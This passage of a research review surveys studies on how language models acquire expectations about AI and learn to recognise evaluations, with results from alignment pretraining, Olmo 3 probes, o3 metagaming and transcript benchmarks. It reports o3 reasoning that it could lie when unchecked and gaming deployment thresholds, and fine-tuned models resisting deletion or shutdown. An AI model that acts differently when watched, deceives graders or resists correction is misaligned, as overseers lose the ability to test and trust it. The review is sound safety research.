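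| Misaligned AIs added in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 |
| Misaligned AIs added at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Aligned AIs added in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Aligned AIs added at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 |

The documents about aligned AIs had a very large effect, which extended to questions without matching documents. Stories of misbehaving AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45 to 51 per cent, and the rise disappeared on questions without matching documents. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model may have had few firm expectations about AI, or its expectations may have cancelled out across questions. Adding the stories late in training produced misaligned choices in about 70 per cent of cases, which is better evidence that they can influence a model.

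The model trained on filtered text chose the misaligned answer less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues take this as evidence that what people write about AI leads models to expect AI to behave badly. Alternatively, a model that has read little about AI may answer as a decent person would. Both explanations may be true, since removing the bad examples would leave the model to draw mostly on examples of human behaviour.

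A document's subject seems to matter more than whether it portrays AI as kind. Tice and colleagues also rewrote old novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind and loyal AI companion, but these worked far less well than documents about high-stakes decisions. The team suggests that the more successful documents may have worked better because they were so similar to the test questions. Each version was also trained only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

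### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues gave every version the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but no reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned answer in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for the model trained on text about aligned AIs throughout. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34 and 9 per cent.

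The model that read about misaligned AIs throughout its training ended up better than the ordinary one, at 27 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When the same kind of document came late in training, the harm partly persisted. The order of the text therefore matters as well as its content, but nobody has a good explanation of how.

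The prompts for the pretrained-only models began with "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", so a model could answer just by predicting what an AI would do. Tice and colleagues also asked post-trained models the questions without this statement, and a large difference remained, as the table's last column shows. These models no longer needed an explicit reminder, but a question about "your successor model" is still a strong hint, and post-training had already taught them to answer as an assistant.

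*Alignment Pretraining* mainly shows descriptive knowledge, specifically expectations about how AIs behave. The models began with random weights, so whatever concept of an AI they had must have come from text. No fine-tuning experiment can show this. The comparison between versions covers only the narrower matter of what they expected of AIs. Even the filtered version kept some basic knowledge of AI and was trained on plenty of text about human exams and bosses.

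The experiment also did not vary what the models read about being tested or monitored. Tice and colleagues mention that developers might want to filter out detailed discussion of how they monitor a model's reasoning, because it could help a model infer when someone is watching. They could test this with the same method, by training one model with such discussions and another without, then comparing how well they notice signs of monitoring. They estimate that training one of their models costs about $35,000, so the experiment is affordable, although a model this small might be bad at noticing monitoring whatever it reads.

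### Generic knowledge of AI

A later study, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), suggests that much of what models say about themselves is also general knowledge about AI. The researchers asked 12 models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways across nine evaluations. In one evaluation, the models predicted how often they would give in when a user disputed a correct answer, for each of many school and university subjects. The researchers measured the correlation between the predictions and the models' actual behaviour, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

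When models saw the exact questions and predicted their own behaviour, the predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Each model's behaviour correlated more strongly, at 0.35, with what the other models predicted about their own behaviour. Models therefore had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They were also biased in their own favour, reporting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

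This supports the fourth view up to a point, because the models had a description of AI assistants but showed little sign of having a separate description of themselves. But the concept BEING TESTED doesn't require much knowledge of one's own habits. Developers test nearly all their models, so a model that applied a generic description of AI to itself could rightly conclude that developers test it, though not that it is in a test now.

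### Telling a model what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, changed what models say about their own identity. They wrote five accounts of what "I" refers to when a language model uses it:

- the file of weights
- the running process and its current context
- the model family, including successors
- the objective the model pursues
- the model's stable preferences

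The training data for each account consisted of 1,200 question-and-answer pairs about what the model is, what else would count as the same self, and when that self ends. The data excluded answers that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement. Fine-tuning five open-weight models on each account separately produced 25 variants.

In one scenario, a maintainer asks the model to approve deleting its weights and replacing them with others that work equally well. Other versions threaten the running process, the family, the objective or the preferences. On average, each variant rejected the proposal that would end its own "I" more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the objective. Variants mostly became *less* likely to reject changes to the other things, so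 the training hadn't simply made them more likely to reject any change.

Hao and Ho also asked the models which three features to carry over into a new deployment. They counted how often a variant included its own "I" and how often it ranked that "I" first. Together with the rejections, this gave three measures for each of five accounts in five models, and 72 of the 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction.

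A further scenario counts against a simpler explanation, that the models had learned to associate "I" with certain words and to object when those words came up next to "delete". In this scenario, a maintainer wants to shut down the model, delete its parameters and give its work to another system. Variants that identified with their weights approved in 74 per cent of cases if the other system was an exact copy, but 18 per cent if it was unrelated. Both proposals mention deleting the parameters, so a reaction to the word "delete" would not produce such a gap. Variants that identified with the running process, which would end either way, rarely approved of either proposal. The original models approved slightly more often when the replacement was unrelated.

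These answers show first-person application, because the models treated an event as a threat to themselves when it would end what they had learned to call "I". But the training text was already in the first person. A model trained to say "I am my weights" doesn't have to infer that the text applies to itself, whereas a model that reads about X100 models does. Hao and Ho also call their starting models base models, but at least two of them, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B-it, had already been through post-training and so already spoke as "I" before the experiment.

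The training therefore redirected an existing concept of self rather than building one. The new text contained no claim that ending is bad, so the models must have got that idea elsewhere, perhaps from stories in which characters want to go on living. They could also have been predicting what an AI with such a view of itself would say. Hao and Ho asked only for choices in imagined scenarios, and the models could not carry out those choices. The change in gpt-oss's decisions about deleting its parameters also rests on a small baseline, because the original model reached a decision in only 9 of 64 trials.

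A model's view of what it is affects which tests it would count as its own. Suppose a developer runs a thousand copies of a model on the same exam. A model that identifies with its weights could think "I am being tested" about every copy, while one that identifies with a single running process could think this only about its own copy. This distinction would suit an experiment on building concepts, because people who take exams have no reason to make it. Researchers could describe an exam that grades a model on how much its copies disagree, without explaining the implications, and then ask the model whether an unusual but correct answer might lower the score. A model that reliably worked this out, and applied it when taking such an exam itself, would have acquired more than a new name for an ordinary human test.

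## When the difference between testing and use appears in training

If text alone can teach a model the difference between being tested and being used, some sign of that difference should exist before post-training. Olmo 3 is useful for checking this because its developers released versions from every stage of training. Two studies from 2026 used these versions, and their results seem to disagree. Heidari and colleagues found that the activations of the pretrained-only models already differ between tests and ordinary chats. Ram Bharadwaj and Robert Kirk counted how often the model mentioned a test in its reasoning and found that it almost never did at the end of pretraining.

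### The probe direction at each stage

Heidari and colleagues computed the direction from their 16 pairs of user and evaluator prompts separately for each stage of Olmo 3, in both the 7-billion and 32-billion parameter versions. They then checked whether the direction also separates 100 real chats from 100 items in MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures a model to say something it believes is false.

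At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every version. The pretrained-only models already separated the two groups. Supervised fine-tuning improved the separation considerably, and DPO and reinforcement learning changed it little. Picking the best of several dozen layers after seeing the results inflates the numbers somewhat, but it does so at every stage.

The team also compared the directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0. The directions after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning had a similarity of at least 0.998 with one another. The direction after pretraining alone had a similarity of 0.72 with these later directions in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

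Heidari and colleagues conclude that post-training stabilises a direction that already exists. This seems right for DPO and reinforcement learning but slightly overstated for fine-tuning. In the smaller model, the directions before and after fine-tuning have a cosine similarity of 0.72, which is an angle of about 44 degrees. The later direction therefore consists of 0.72 units of the old direction and 0.69 units of a direction at right angles to it, so fine-tuning added almost as much as it kept. In the larger model, the figures are 0.83 and 0.56.

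Some of this change may be unrelated to tests. The probe reads activations at the end of the prompt, after the special markers that a chat format puts around a user's message. Ettinger and colleagues had removed these markers from the instruction data used in midtraining, because models trained with the markers kept printing them in their answers. If the pretrained-only models received the markers in this experiment, they had probably never learned what the markers mean, and learning the chat format could have turned the direction by itself. One could check this by measuring how far fine-tuning turns an unrelated direction, such as the one for whether a prompt is about cooking or sport.

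At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC also fell below 0.5, meaning that test items looked more like messages from a real user than real chats did. In Nvidia's Nemotron model, the team averaged the score over all the tokens of a prompt and got an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and later layers. They had set the probe's cutoff with two other benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of common misconceptions, and with that cutoff the probe did worse than guessing on the honesty items. So the side of the direction that meant "test" depended on the benchmark. A single concept of a test should put all three benchmarks on the same side, so the probe may partly be picking up the format of the prompts.

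### What steering adds

A direction could exist in a pretrained-only model without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Heidari and colleagues steered the activations towards the evaluator side while the models answered 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 graded each answer from 0 (no sign that the model thinks it is being evaluated) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks so). The average grades were all below 0.1 without steering. Steering raised them by up to about 0.7 points in the finished 7B Olmo, 0.2 in the finished 32B Olmo and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B.

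Olmo models from every stage of training responded to steering to some extent, including those that had only been pretrained. The layers that responded were scattered in the pretrained-only models, but after fine-tuning they formed a narrower band that stayed in much the same place. The study's abstract says that the effect of steering grows with each stage of training, but this is true only of the 7B model. The 32B model responded most strongly when it had only been pretrained. Its response then weakened, and partly recovered after reinforcement learning.

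These results suggest that pretraining and midtraining had already connected the direction to what the model says. They would be more convincing with a random direction as a control, which the team used when classifying prompts but not when steering. The control matters most at the strongest setting, where the added vector was about as long as a typical activation. It would be surprising if adding a random vector made a model talk about evaluators, but this is easy to check.

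### How rarely the models mention a test

Without steering, the models hardly ever mentioned being evaluated. Heidari and colleagues sampled three responses to each of the 1,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of responses with any sign of evaluation awareness (a grade of 1 or more) and the percentage with explicit awareness (a grade of 2 or 3).

| Olmo 3 version | 7B, any sign | 7B, explicit | 32B, any sign | 32B, explicit |
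|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| After DPO | 2.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

The whole increase consists of weak or ambiguous remarks, such as "The user might be testing consistency here." Explicit remarks were, if anything, more common before post-training. In the 32B model, they fell from 16 in 3,000 responses to between two and four, though these counts are too small to be strong evidence.

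The rates also depend on the grader's instructions. Under a second set, which required a score from 0 to 100 and defined only the ends of the scale, GPT-5.4 found evaluation awareness in 57 to 67 per cent of responses from post-trained Olmo models. The team read 80 responses, drawn from four models, that scored high under these instructions and 0 under the original ones. Only four of the 80 responses mentioned evaluation. Most of the others were about the role the prompt had assigned the model, so the lower rates from the original instructions are more believable.

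One would expect a model to make such remarks mostly about prompts that the probe scores as test-like. But across all layers of the six models, the correlation between the probe's score and the grade stayed under 0.19. This sounds worse than it is, because remarks are so rare. If a share *p* of responses contain a remark, and the probe ranks every one of these above all the rest, the rank correlation is still only

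√3 × √(p(1 − p))

The maximum possible correlation is 0.39 for Qwen3-32B, where *p* is about 0.053, and 0.07 for Nemotron, where *p* is 0.0017. Nemotron's correlation therefore had to be low.

The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the best correlation from a random direction was higher than the best one from the probe. In the other two, the probe's best correlation was slightly higher, at 0.188 versus 0.134 in Qwen3-32B and 0.159 versus 0.124 in the 7B Olmo. A direction that separates a benchmark from ordinary chats is therefore of very little use for predicting which benchmark items will lead the model to say it is being tested.

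### Mentions of tests from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), whose work Heidari and colleagues cite, measured only what the model writes, but at many more points in training. They used 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, mostly harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and sampled eight responses to each. They then used another model to check whether the reasoning in each response mentioned that the prompt might be a test.

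An untrained network can't write a reasoning trace. By the end of pretraining, 68 per cent of the responses contained a complete trace, and about 1.2 per cent of these traces (roughly 29 out of 2,400) mentioned a test. In the released pretrained-only model, which had also been through midtraining and the long-context stage, about 15 per cent of traces did. A reader of the study, with help from an AI model, repeated the measurement on the versions in between and found that most of the increase came from the long-context stage.

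The training data may explain the jump. According to figures from Ettinger and colleagues, about 8 per cent of the midtraining tokens are reasoning traces written by other models, and two thirds of the long-context data come from the same midtraining mix. If these traces caused the jump, one would expect it to start in midtraining. But midtraining cut the text into pieces of 8,192 tokens regardless of where documents ended, while the long-context stage used pieces up to eight times as long and split fewer documents. Olmo may therefore have seen many more complete traces in the long-context stage, including any remarks about tests in them. This is a guess, and the rerun was informal. On the strictest reading of "text alone", only the 1.2 per cent is relevant.

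The rate at which the model mentioned tests fell slightly during supervised fine-tuning but stayed high. It dropped sharply after DPO, then rose during reinforcement learning by a factor of about 1.5 on average. On Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts and the fewest mentions, it rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5. An earlier comparison by Aranguri and Bloom (2026) also points to reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 differs from Olmo 3 only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it mentioned tests roughly twice as often.

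For fine-tuning, the cause is fairly clear. Bharadwaj and Kirk looked at 6,735 safety prompts that occur in both the fine-tuning data and the DPO data. DeepSeek R1 had written the fine-tuning answers, and 21 per cent of them mentioned a test. These examples showed Olmo another chatbot wondering whether someone was testing it, so Olmo didn't have to discover the habit for itself. Since R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, Olmo may even have copied a habit that rewards had strengthened in R1.

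In some traces, the only mention is of a user who may be probing the AI's limits, not of an evaluation by a developer. That is a reasonable suspicion about a person who asks for help with a crime.

### Why did DPO reduce the mentions?

The fall after DPO is surprising because, on the same 6,735 prompts, 8 per cent of the chosen answers mentioned a test and only 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones did. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8 per cent is still well below the 21 per cent in the fine-tuning data, so the model was now learning from many good answers that didn't mention a test.

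Critics have objected that DPO strengthens whatever distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, regardless of how common the remarks were in earlier data. If mentions occur independently in the two answers, then in about 787 of 10,000 pairs only the chosen answer mentions a test (10,000 × 0.08 × 0.984), and in about 147 only the rejected answer does (10,000 × 0.016 × 0.92). The remaining pairs carry no information about mentions. The informative pairs favour mentioning a test by more than five to one, so DPO should have *raised* the rate, whatever it was after fine-tuning.

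The calculation treats a mention as learnable separately from the rest of the answer, and the critic who proposed it called it a caricature. DPO trains on whole answers, and mentions may occur alongside another feature that it discourages. DPO also only compares the two answers, so both can become less probable if the model moves towards a third kind of answer, which might rarely mention tests. Bharadwaj and Kirk also seem to have taken the answers from the datasets for the 7B model, although they measured mentions in the 32B model.

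The fall may also be limited to harmful requests. On the honesty prompts used by Heidari and colleagues, DPO reduced the mentions in the 7B model, but they rose slightly in the 32B model.

### Representing, reasoning and speaking

The two studies don't conflict, because they measured different things. Olmo came to represent the difference between tests and chats, to be able to write out its reasoning, and to be inclined to mention its suspicions there at different times. The ability to write a complete trace developed during pretraining. The inclination to mention a test appeared mostly after pretraining, then went up and down with each kind of training. The internal difference was already present in the released base model, but this evidence doesn't show how much of it came from pretraining and how much from the two shorter stages that followed. Running the same probe on the version from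 the end of pretraining would answer that.

DPO provides the clearest evidence that the internal difference and the inclination to speak can change separately. On the safety prompts, mentions fell sharply, while the probe direction barely moved from where fine-tuning had left it. If the model had lost or weakened its concept of a test, the direction would probably have changed too. But the two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is imperfect. The stable direction also shows only that the model still encodes "real user" and "AI evaluator" in the same way. The model might apply that distinction to fewer prompts.

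Counting remarks can mislead us about when a model acquires a situational concept. For Olmo, it would put the date much too late and suggest that the model partly lost the concept during DPO and then got it back.

### Reinforcement learning and metagaming

Reinforcement learning has increased such remarks in other models as well. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported on a part of the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that rewarded it for solving problems and came before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) return to these results in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of responses in which o3 said it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during this training. None of the training tasks were alignment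 evaluations. The model never said it was in one during tests of engineering skill, so it wasn't just repeating the phrase everywhere.

Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports that such statements became more common during training. By the end, they were about as frequent as in Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had used a different training procedure.

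Schoen and Nitishinskaya think evaluation awareness is part of a broader habit they call *metagaming*. In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game, for instance by guessing that a door must matter because the game master described it at length. A language model metagames when it reasons about how someone might grade or monitor its answer and the scenario doesn't provide that information. It can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in use, and even if its guess about the grading is wrong.

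In one scenario, the developers ask o3 for a copy of survey answers it already gave in private. The model reasons that it could lie because nobody can check, and then that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two sets. In another, it speculates about how a program could score its answer by looking for keywords, and refers to the same setting as both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". During this part of training, metagaming became more common on both alignment tests and tests of engineering skill. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in at least one scenario metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

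By the end of training, o3 also used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more of those uses referred to something judging it from outside the scenario. GPT-5 sometimes wrongly names Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as the likely source of a test. It seems to use the name "Redwood" for nearly anything connected with AI safety.

If o3 reasons mainly about what a grader will reward, the difference between testing and use may not be the one that matters for its behavior. In a note to the study, OpenAI describes steering o3 with pairs of prompts from the same earlier work that Heidari and colleagues drew on. The results were mixed, and in some tests pushing the activations in either direction stopped the model from misbehaving. The team concluded that "evaluation versus deployment" is not the right concept, at least for this model. For a model trained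 largely on automatically graded problems, "will something score this?" might well be a more useful question than "is this a test or real use?", because a grader scores its answers in both training and tests.

### Does reward create the concept?

An empiricist who thinks text is enough can say that reinforcement learning only makes an existing concept useful. Someone who thinks text doesn't teach a model to apply the concept to itself might say that reward does. The results from o3 on recognition mostly support the first view. While o3's remarks about tests became ten times as common, its ability to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, when asked, did not improve significantly. OpenAI takes this as a sign that training made the model more likely to mention tests, not better able to recognise them.

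Reinforcement learning is also an unlikely source of a completely new concept, because it can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and considers how the answer will be graded in 2 per cent of all attempts. The chance that it does so in at least one of the eight is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. If that attempt then does better than the others, training makes this kind of reasoning more likely. If the model considers grading in only one attempt in 10,000, the chance is less than 0.1 per cent, and training will rarely have any such reasoning to reinforce. The first few cases therefore have to come from another source, such as training text.

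Such attempts would do better because they anticipate what the grader checks. A programmer who wonders what a hidden test will check writes code that handles unusual inputs. If a checker accepts only one of several correct formats, guessing which one improves the chance of passing. A model that has learned to think about graders could carry the habit over to alignment tests, which would explain why o3's remarks increased on them without any training on such tests. It is hard to say whether this happened in Olmo, because its developers didn't release the attempts it wrote during reinforcement learning.

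Another o3 scenario fits the idea that the model uses the concept when it is useful. The prompt stated that o3 was being evaluated and that its developers would not deploy it if it scored *above* a certain threshold. As training went on, the model reasoned more about the evaluation. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya changed the prompt so that a score *below* the threshold blocked deployment, this reasoning did not increase. The model had the same information about its situation in both versions, but only the first created a conflict between doing well and being deployed. If the model had gradually learned what an evaluation is, it should have mentioned the evaluation more in both.

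Reward could still help a model apply the concept of grading to itself. In one trace, o3 writes that "we only care about grade for this conversation", which connects grading with the exchange it is in. Text about graders rarely gives a reader reason to make that connection, while reinforcement learning rewards it thousands of times. But the model might already have been able to make the connection and had no reason to. The new uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" are just as ambiguous. They could be names for something the model had no concept of before, or ordinary words attached to a concept it got from reading about examiners and referees. The second seems more likely, because both words already have to do with watching or scoring.

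If reward makes the concept useful, models should also act on it more as training goes on. Bharadwaj and Kirk checked this by comparing responses to the same Fortress question. They kept the question the same because questions that make a model suspect a test are often ones it would refuse anyway. During reinforcement learning, responses that mentioned a test tended to become more likely to be refusals than responses that didn't, but the difference varied a lot from one version to the next. During fine-tuning there was no clear trend.

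Later training can hide the result. Between the end of this part of o3's training and the model's release, metagaming in a scenario about falsifying a log fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of responses, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may still have thought about the grader without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. But in the scenario with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model didn't show that it knew it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases.

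Olmo 3 provides a more direct way to separate the effects of reward and imitation. Ettinger and colleagues also released RL-Zero, a version that applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained-only model. It skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so it never trained on the R1 answers, which contain frequent remarks about tests. If RL-Zero made such remarks more often as it was rewarded for mathematics and code, the increase couldn't come from those answers. The first few remarks could still come from the reasoning traces in midtraining, so a complete experiment would apply the same reinforcement learning to a model whose earlier training text contained no such remarks.

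## Whether models recognise tests or only the look of tests

Tests for language models tend to look alike. Many are multiple-choice questions or neat word problems, while real users write half-finished sentences and paste in error messages. Layout alone is often enough to tell the two apart. A model might also use the topic, or recognise a published benchmark from its training text. It could do all of this without knowing that the purpose of a test is to find something out about the model.

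### An egg in Denver

Suppose a user in Denver asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. A researcher rewrites the request as "Which boiling time is best for an egg at 1,600 metres?" and adds four lettered options. The prompt now looks like an exam question, although the user's purpose is the same and nobody will mark the answer. If a probe classifies the first version as ordinary use and the second as a test, it is responding to the layout.

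In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova tried this by training a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish exam questions in three benchmarks from real chatbot requests of similar length. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt in the table, which shows the percentage of each kind that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Second probe |
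|---|---|---|
| Exam questions from benchmarks | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0 | 100 |
| Real requests | 0 | 0 |
| Real requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe classified nearly all the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without the exam layout had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't simply responding to formal language.

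Devbunova concludes from the second probe that the model does represent the context, and that a probe can find it once format no longer reveals the answer. This may be too generous, because the "tests" in the second row are single opening lines of dialogues, which contain little or no sign that anyone is testing the reader. A probe that gets them all right has probably learned the style of that dataset's dialogues.

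Researchers therefore need to present the same format in different circumstances, as well as the same content in different formats. The prompt should include some evidence of the circumstances, such as a note from a parent who is stuck on a child's homework. Researchers also need kinds of test that the probe wasn't trained on. For example, an airport that hides a replica gun in a suitcase to check its scanners is running a test that looks nothing like an exam.

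Devbunova did try one unfamiliar kind of test, harmful requests from two safety benchmarks. Neither probe classified any of the 920 prompts as a test. A criminal could send the same requests outside a test, so this is not clearly a failure. But Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had found that probes on the larger Llama 3.3 70B classified current safety evaluations as tests. Whether a probe classifies a prompt as a test evidently depends a good deal on the model and on the prompts used to build the probe.

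### Asking models about transcripts

Other researchers ask the model directly. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) covers seven components of situational awareness, and in part of it models judge whether a short text comes from testing or deployment. Needham and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark for this ability, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall. On transcripts of *agentic* tasks, in which a model uses tools, the best score was 0.95.

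It is unclear how people compare. Devbunova reports a human score of about 0.92, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.82. The lower figure may be for chats only, since Nayan and colleagues used only chat transcripts. They tested 37 open-weight models on 500 of these chats, and the best, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.71.

On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best score fell to 0.62. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.68 to 0.51 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.64 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Both recognised over 90 per cent of the genuine exam questions as tests, but they also mistook almost all of the rewritten requests for tests. Their earlier scores must have depended heavily on format. The mistake is understandable, though, because a person who saw only the egg question with its four options would also take it for an exam question.

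*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated Needham's method for newer models. Its collection has 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including published chat logs and coding sessions. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, such as "Do you think the interaction is from an evaluation of the language model?" Because a question can suit one model and not another, the researchers chose the best set for each. The 12 models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each company's series, the newest model scored highest.

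These scores are well above 0.5, but 0.5 is not quite the right baseline. About 76 per cent of the tests are chats, compared with 56 per cent of the real transcripts. A model that called every chat a test and every agentic session real use would score

(1 + 0.76 − 0.56) / 2 = 0.60

without recognising anything.

Li and colleagues also found that judgements of how test-like a session is vary with which model appears in it, a confound nobody had measured before. They took real coding sessions involving six different models and had each model judge all the sessions. Every judge found the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and the identity of the model in the session explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the judgements. Since all the sessions were real, this effect can't come from some of them being tests. They developed a correction, but the scores above are uncorrected.

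A different problem arises with GPT-5.4's answers about two of the benchmarks, one made up of software problems and the other of professional tasks with economic value. When asked where these transcripts came from, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose testing. When asked what motivated them, it nearly always chose a practical task over measuring the model's performance. A model that understands what a benchmark is for should see that these answers conflict. But the tasks are practical, so GPT-5.4 may have taken the second question to be about the task inside the transcript.

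### The same task in real use and in a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute came closest to holding the task constant while changing the circumstances. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started with logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant. A language model summarised the tasks in the logs. The researchers then ran the same tasks in a simulation, where another model played the user and invented the tools' output. They showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to be a test.

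The best model, a preview version of Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and most models did worse than guessing. The researchers also loaded single transcripts into a model's context, as if it had just had the conversation, and asked whether that had been a test. This is closer to having the model apply the concept to its own situation, and the result was similar. The models reported a test about as often after real sessions as after simulated ones.

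The models did much better when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. They often explained that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish clues in the *environment*, such as implausible tool output, from clues in the *task*. Their simulation had removed most of the environment clues but not the task clues. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly reports that suspicion in open-weight models depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

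The models' failure on ordinary tasks doesn't count against their having a concept of testing, since a good enough simulation gives them nothing to notice. Their success on sabotage tasks is more interesting, because a model that reasons "nobody would normally hand this job to an assistant" is considering why someone set the task. But sensitive topics and testing were correlated in these data, so the models may label anything sensitive as a test. To rule that out, Souly and colleagues would need genuine requests with equally high stakes.

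*Why did my model do that?* distinguishes awareness of a test from "simulation awareness", in which a model notices only that the setting feels artificial. This distinction suggests using artificial settings that are not tests as another control. Examples include sales demonstrations and some training exercises with invented customers. None of the transcript benchmarks above has a separate category for such settings.

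### Does recognition grow with the size of the model?

If larger models were steadily better at recognising tests, developers could predict how well future models would recognise them. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claim to have found such a trend. They used Nguyen and colleagues' method to compute a probe direction from about 200 pairs of prompts, and checked how well it separated 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset. They report that the probe's performance across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters followed a *power law*, a curve on which every doubling in size multiplies the value by the same factor.

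Their graph shows how far the AUROC is from 0.5 at each model's best layer, so an AUROC of 0.3, with the two groups reversed, counts the same as 0.7. The study left out the Qwen models, whose smaller versions scored unusually high, because earlier work suggested that they had seen some benchmarks in training. It describes no control for format. Changing the chat template around the same prompts substantially changed the score of the one model the team tested this on.

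In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the experiment with more sizes per family and Qwen included, and the power law disappeared. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best AUROC rose from 0.71 in the smallest model to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59 as the models got bigger. The highest score, 0.87, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, which did no better than guessing when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

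Manek checked for memorisation by giving the models the first 60 per cent of a question and comparing their continuations with the rest. The continuations had little in common with the originals, so the models had probably not memorised the questions. But this check doesn't control for format, which a model can recognise in a question it has never seen.

The study's main finding is that the best layer for the probe varies between models. It is near the end of the network in several of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models, and at the very beginning in the two largest Qwen models. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly.

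Manek's method suggests that the direction found in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen separates the two sets of prompts by the tokens they happen to contain. The best layer was at a relative depth of 0.021, which by the study's numbering is the first of 48 layers, and Manek read the activations on their way into each layer. At that point the network has only looked up a fixed set of numbers for each token and hasn't yet related the tokens to one another. Manek also computed the direction from a single token, the letter of the answer. So if the description of the method is accurate, the direction at this depth reflects little more than the difference between the letters A and B. It still gave an AUROC of 0.75, which must come from the tokens in the prompts and so is no evidence of an abstract representation of testing. Chaudhary and colleagues used much the same method, so it would be worth checking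 their results in the same way.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. To see which clues the models used, they had a larger model sort the explanations. In the three models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90 per cent of the explanations mentioned formatting or obviously made-up details. At around 12 billion parameters, the share fell to about 60 per cent. In another 35 per cent or so, the model named a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt.

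This apparent progress from recognising how tests look to understanding what a test is may not be real, because a model's stated reason may not be what decided its answer, as Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge. Remembering a benchmark by name is also different from working out a prompt's purpose. The prompts in their study don't vary format and context independently. In one of the two sets, every test is a school mathematics problem and every other prompt comes from a real chat, so a larger model could mention purpose while still relying on layout.

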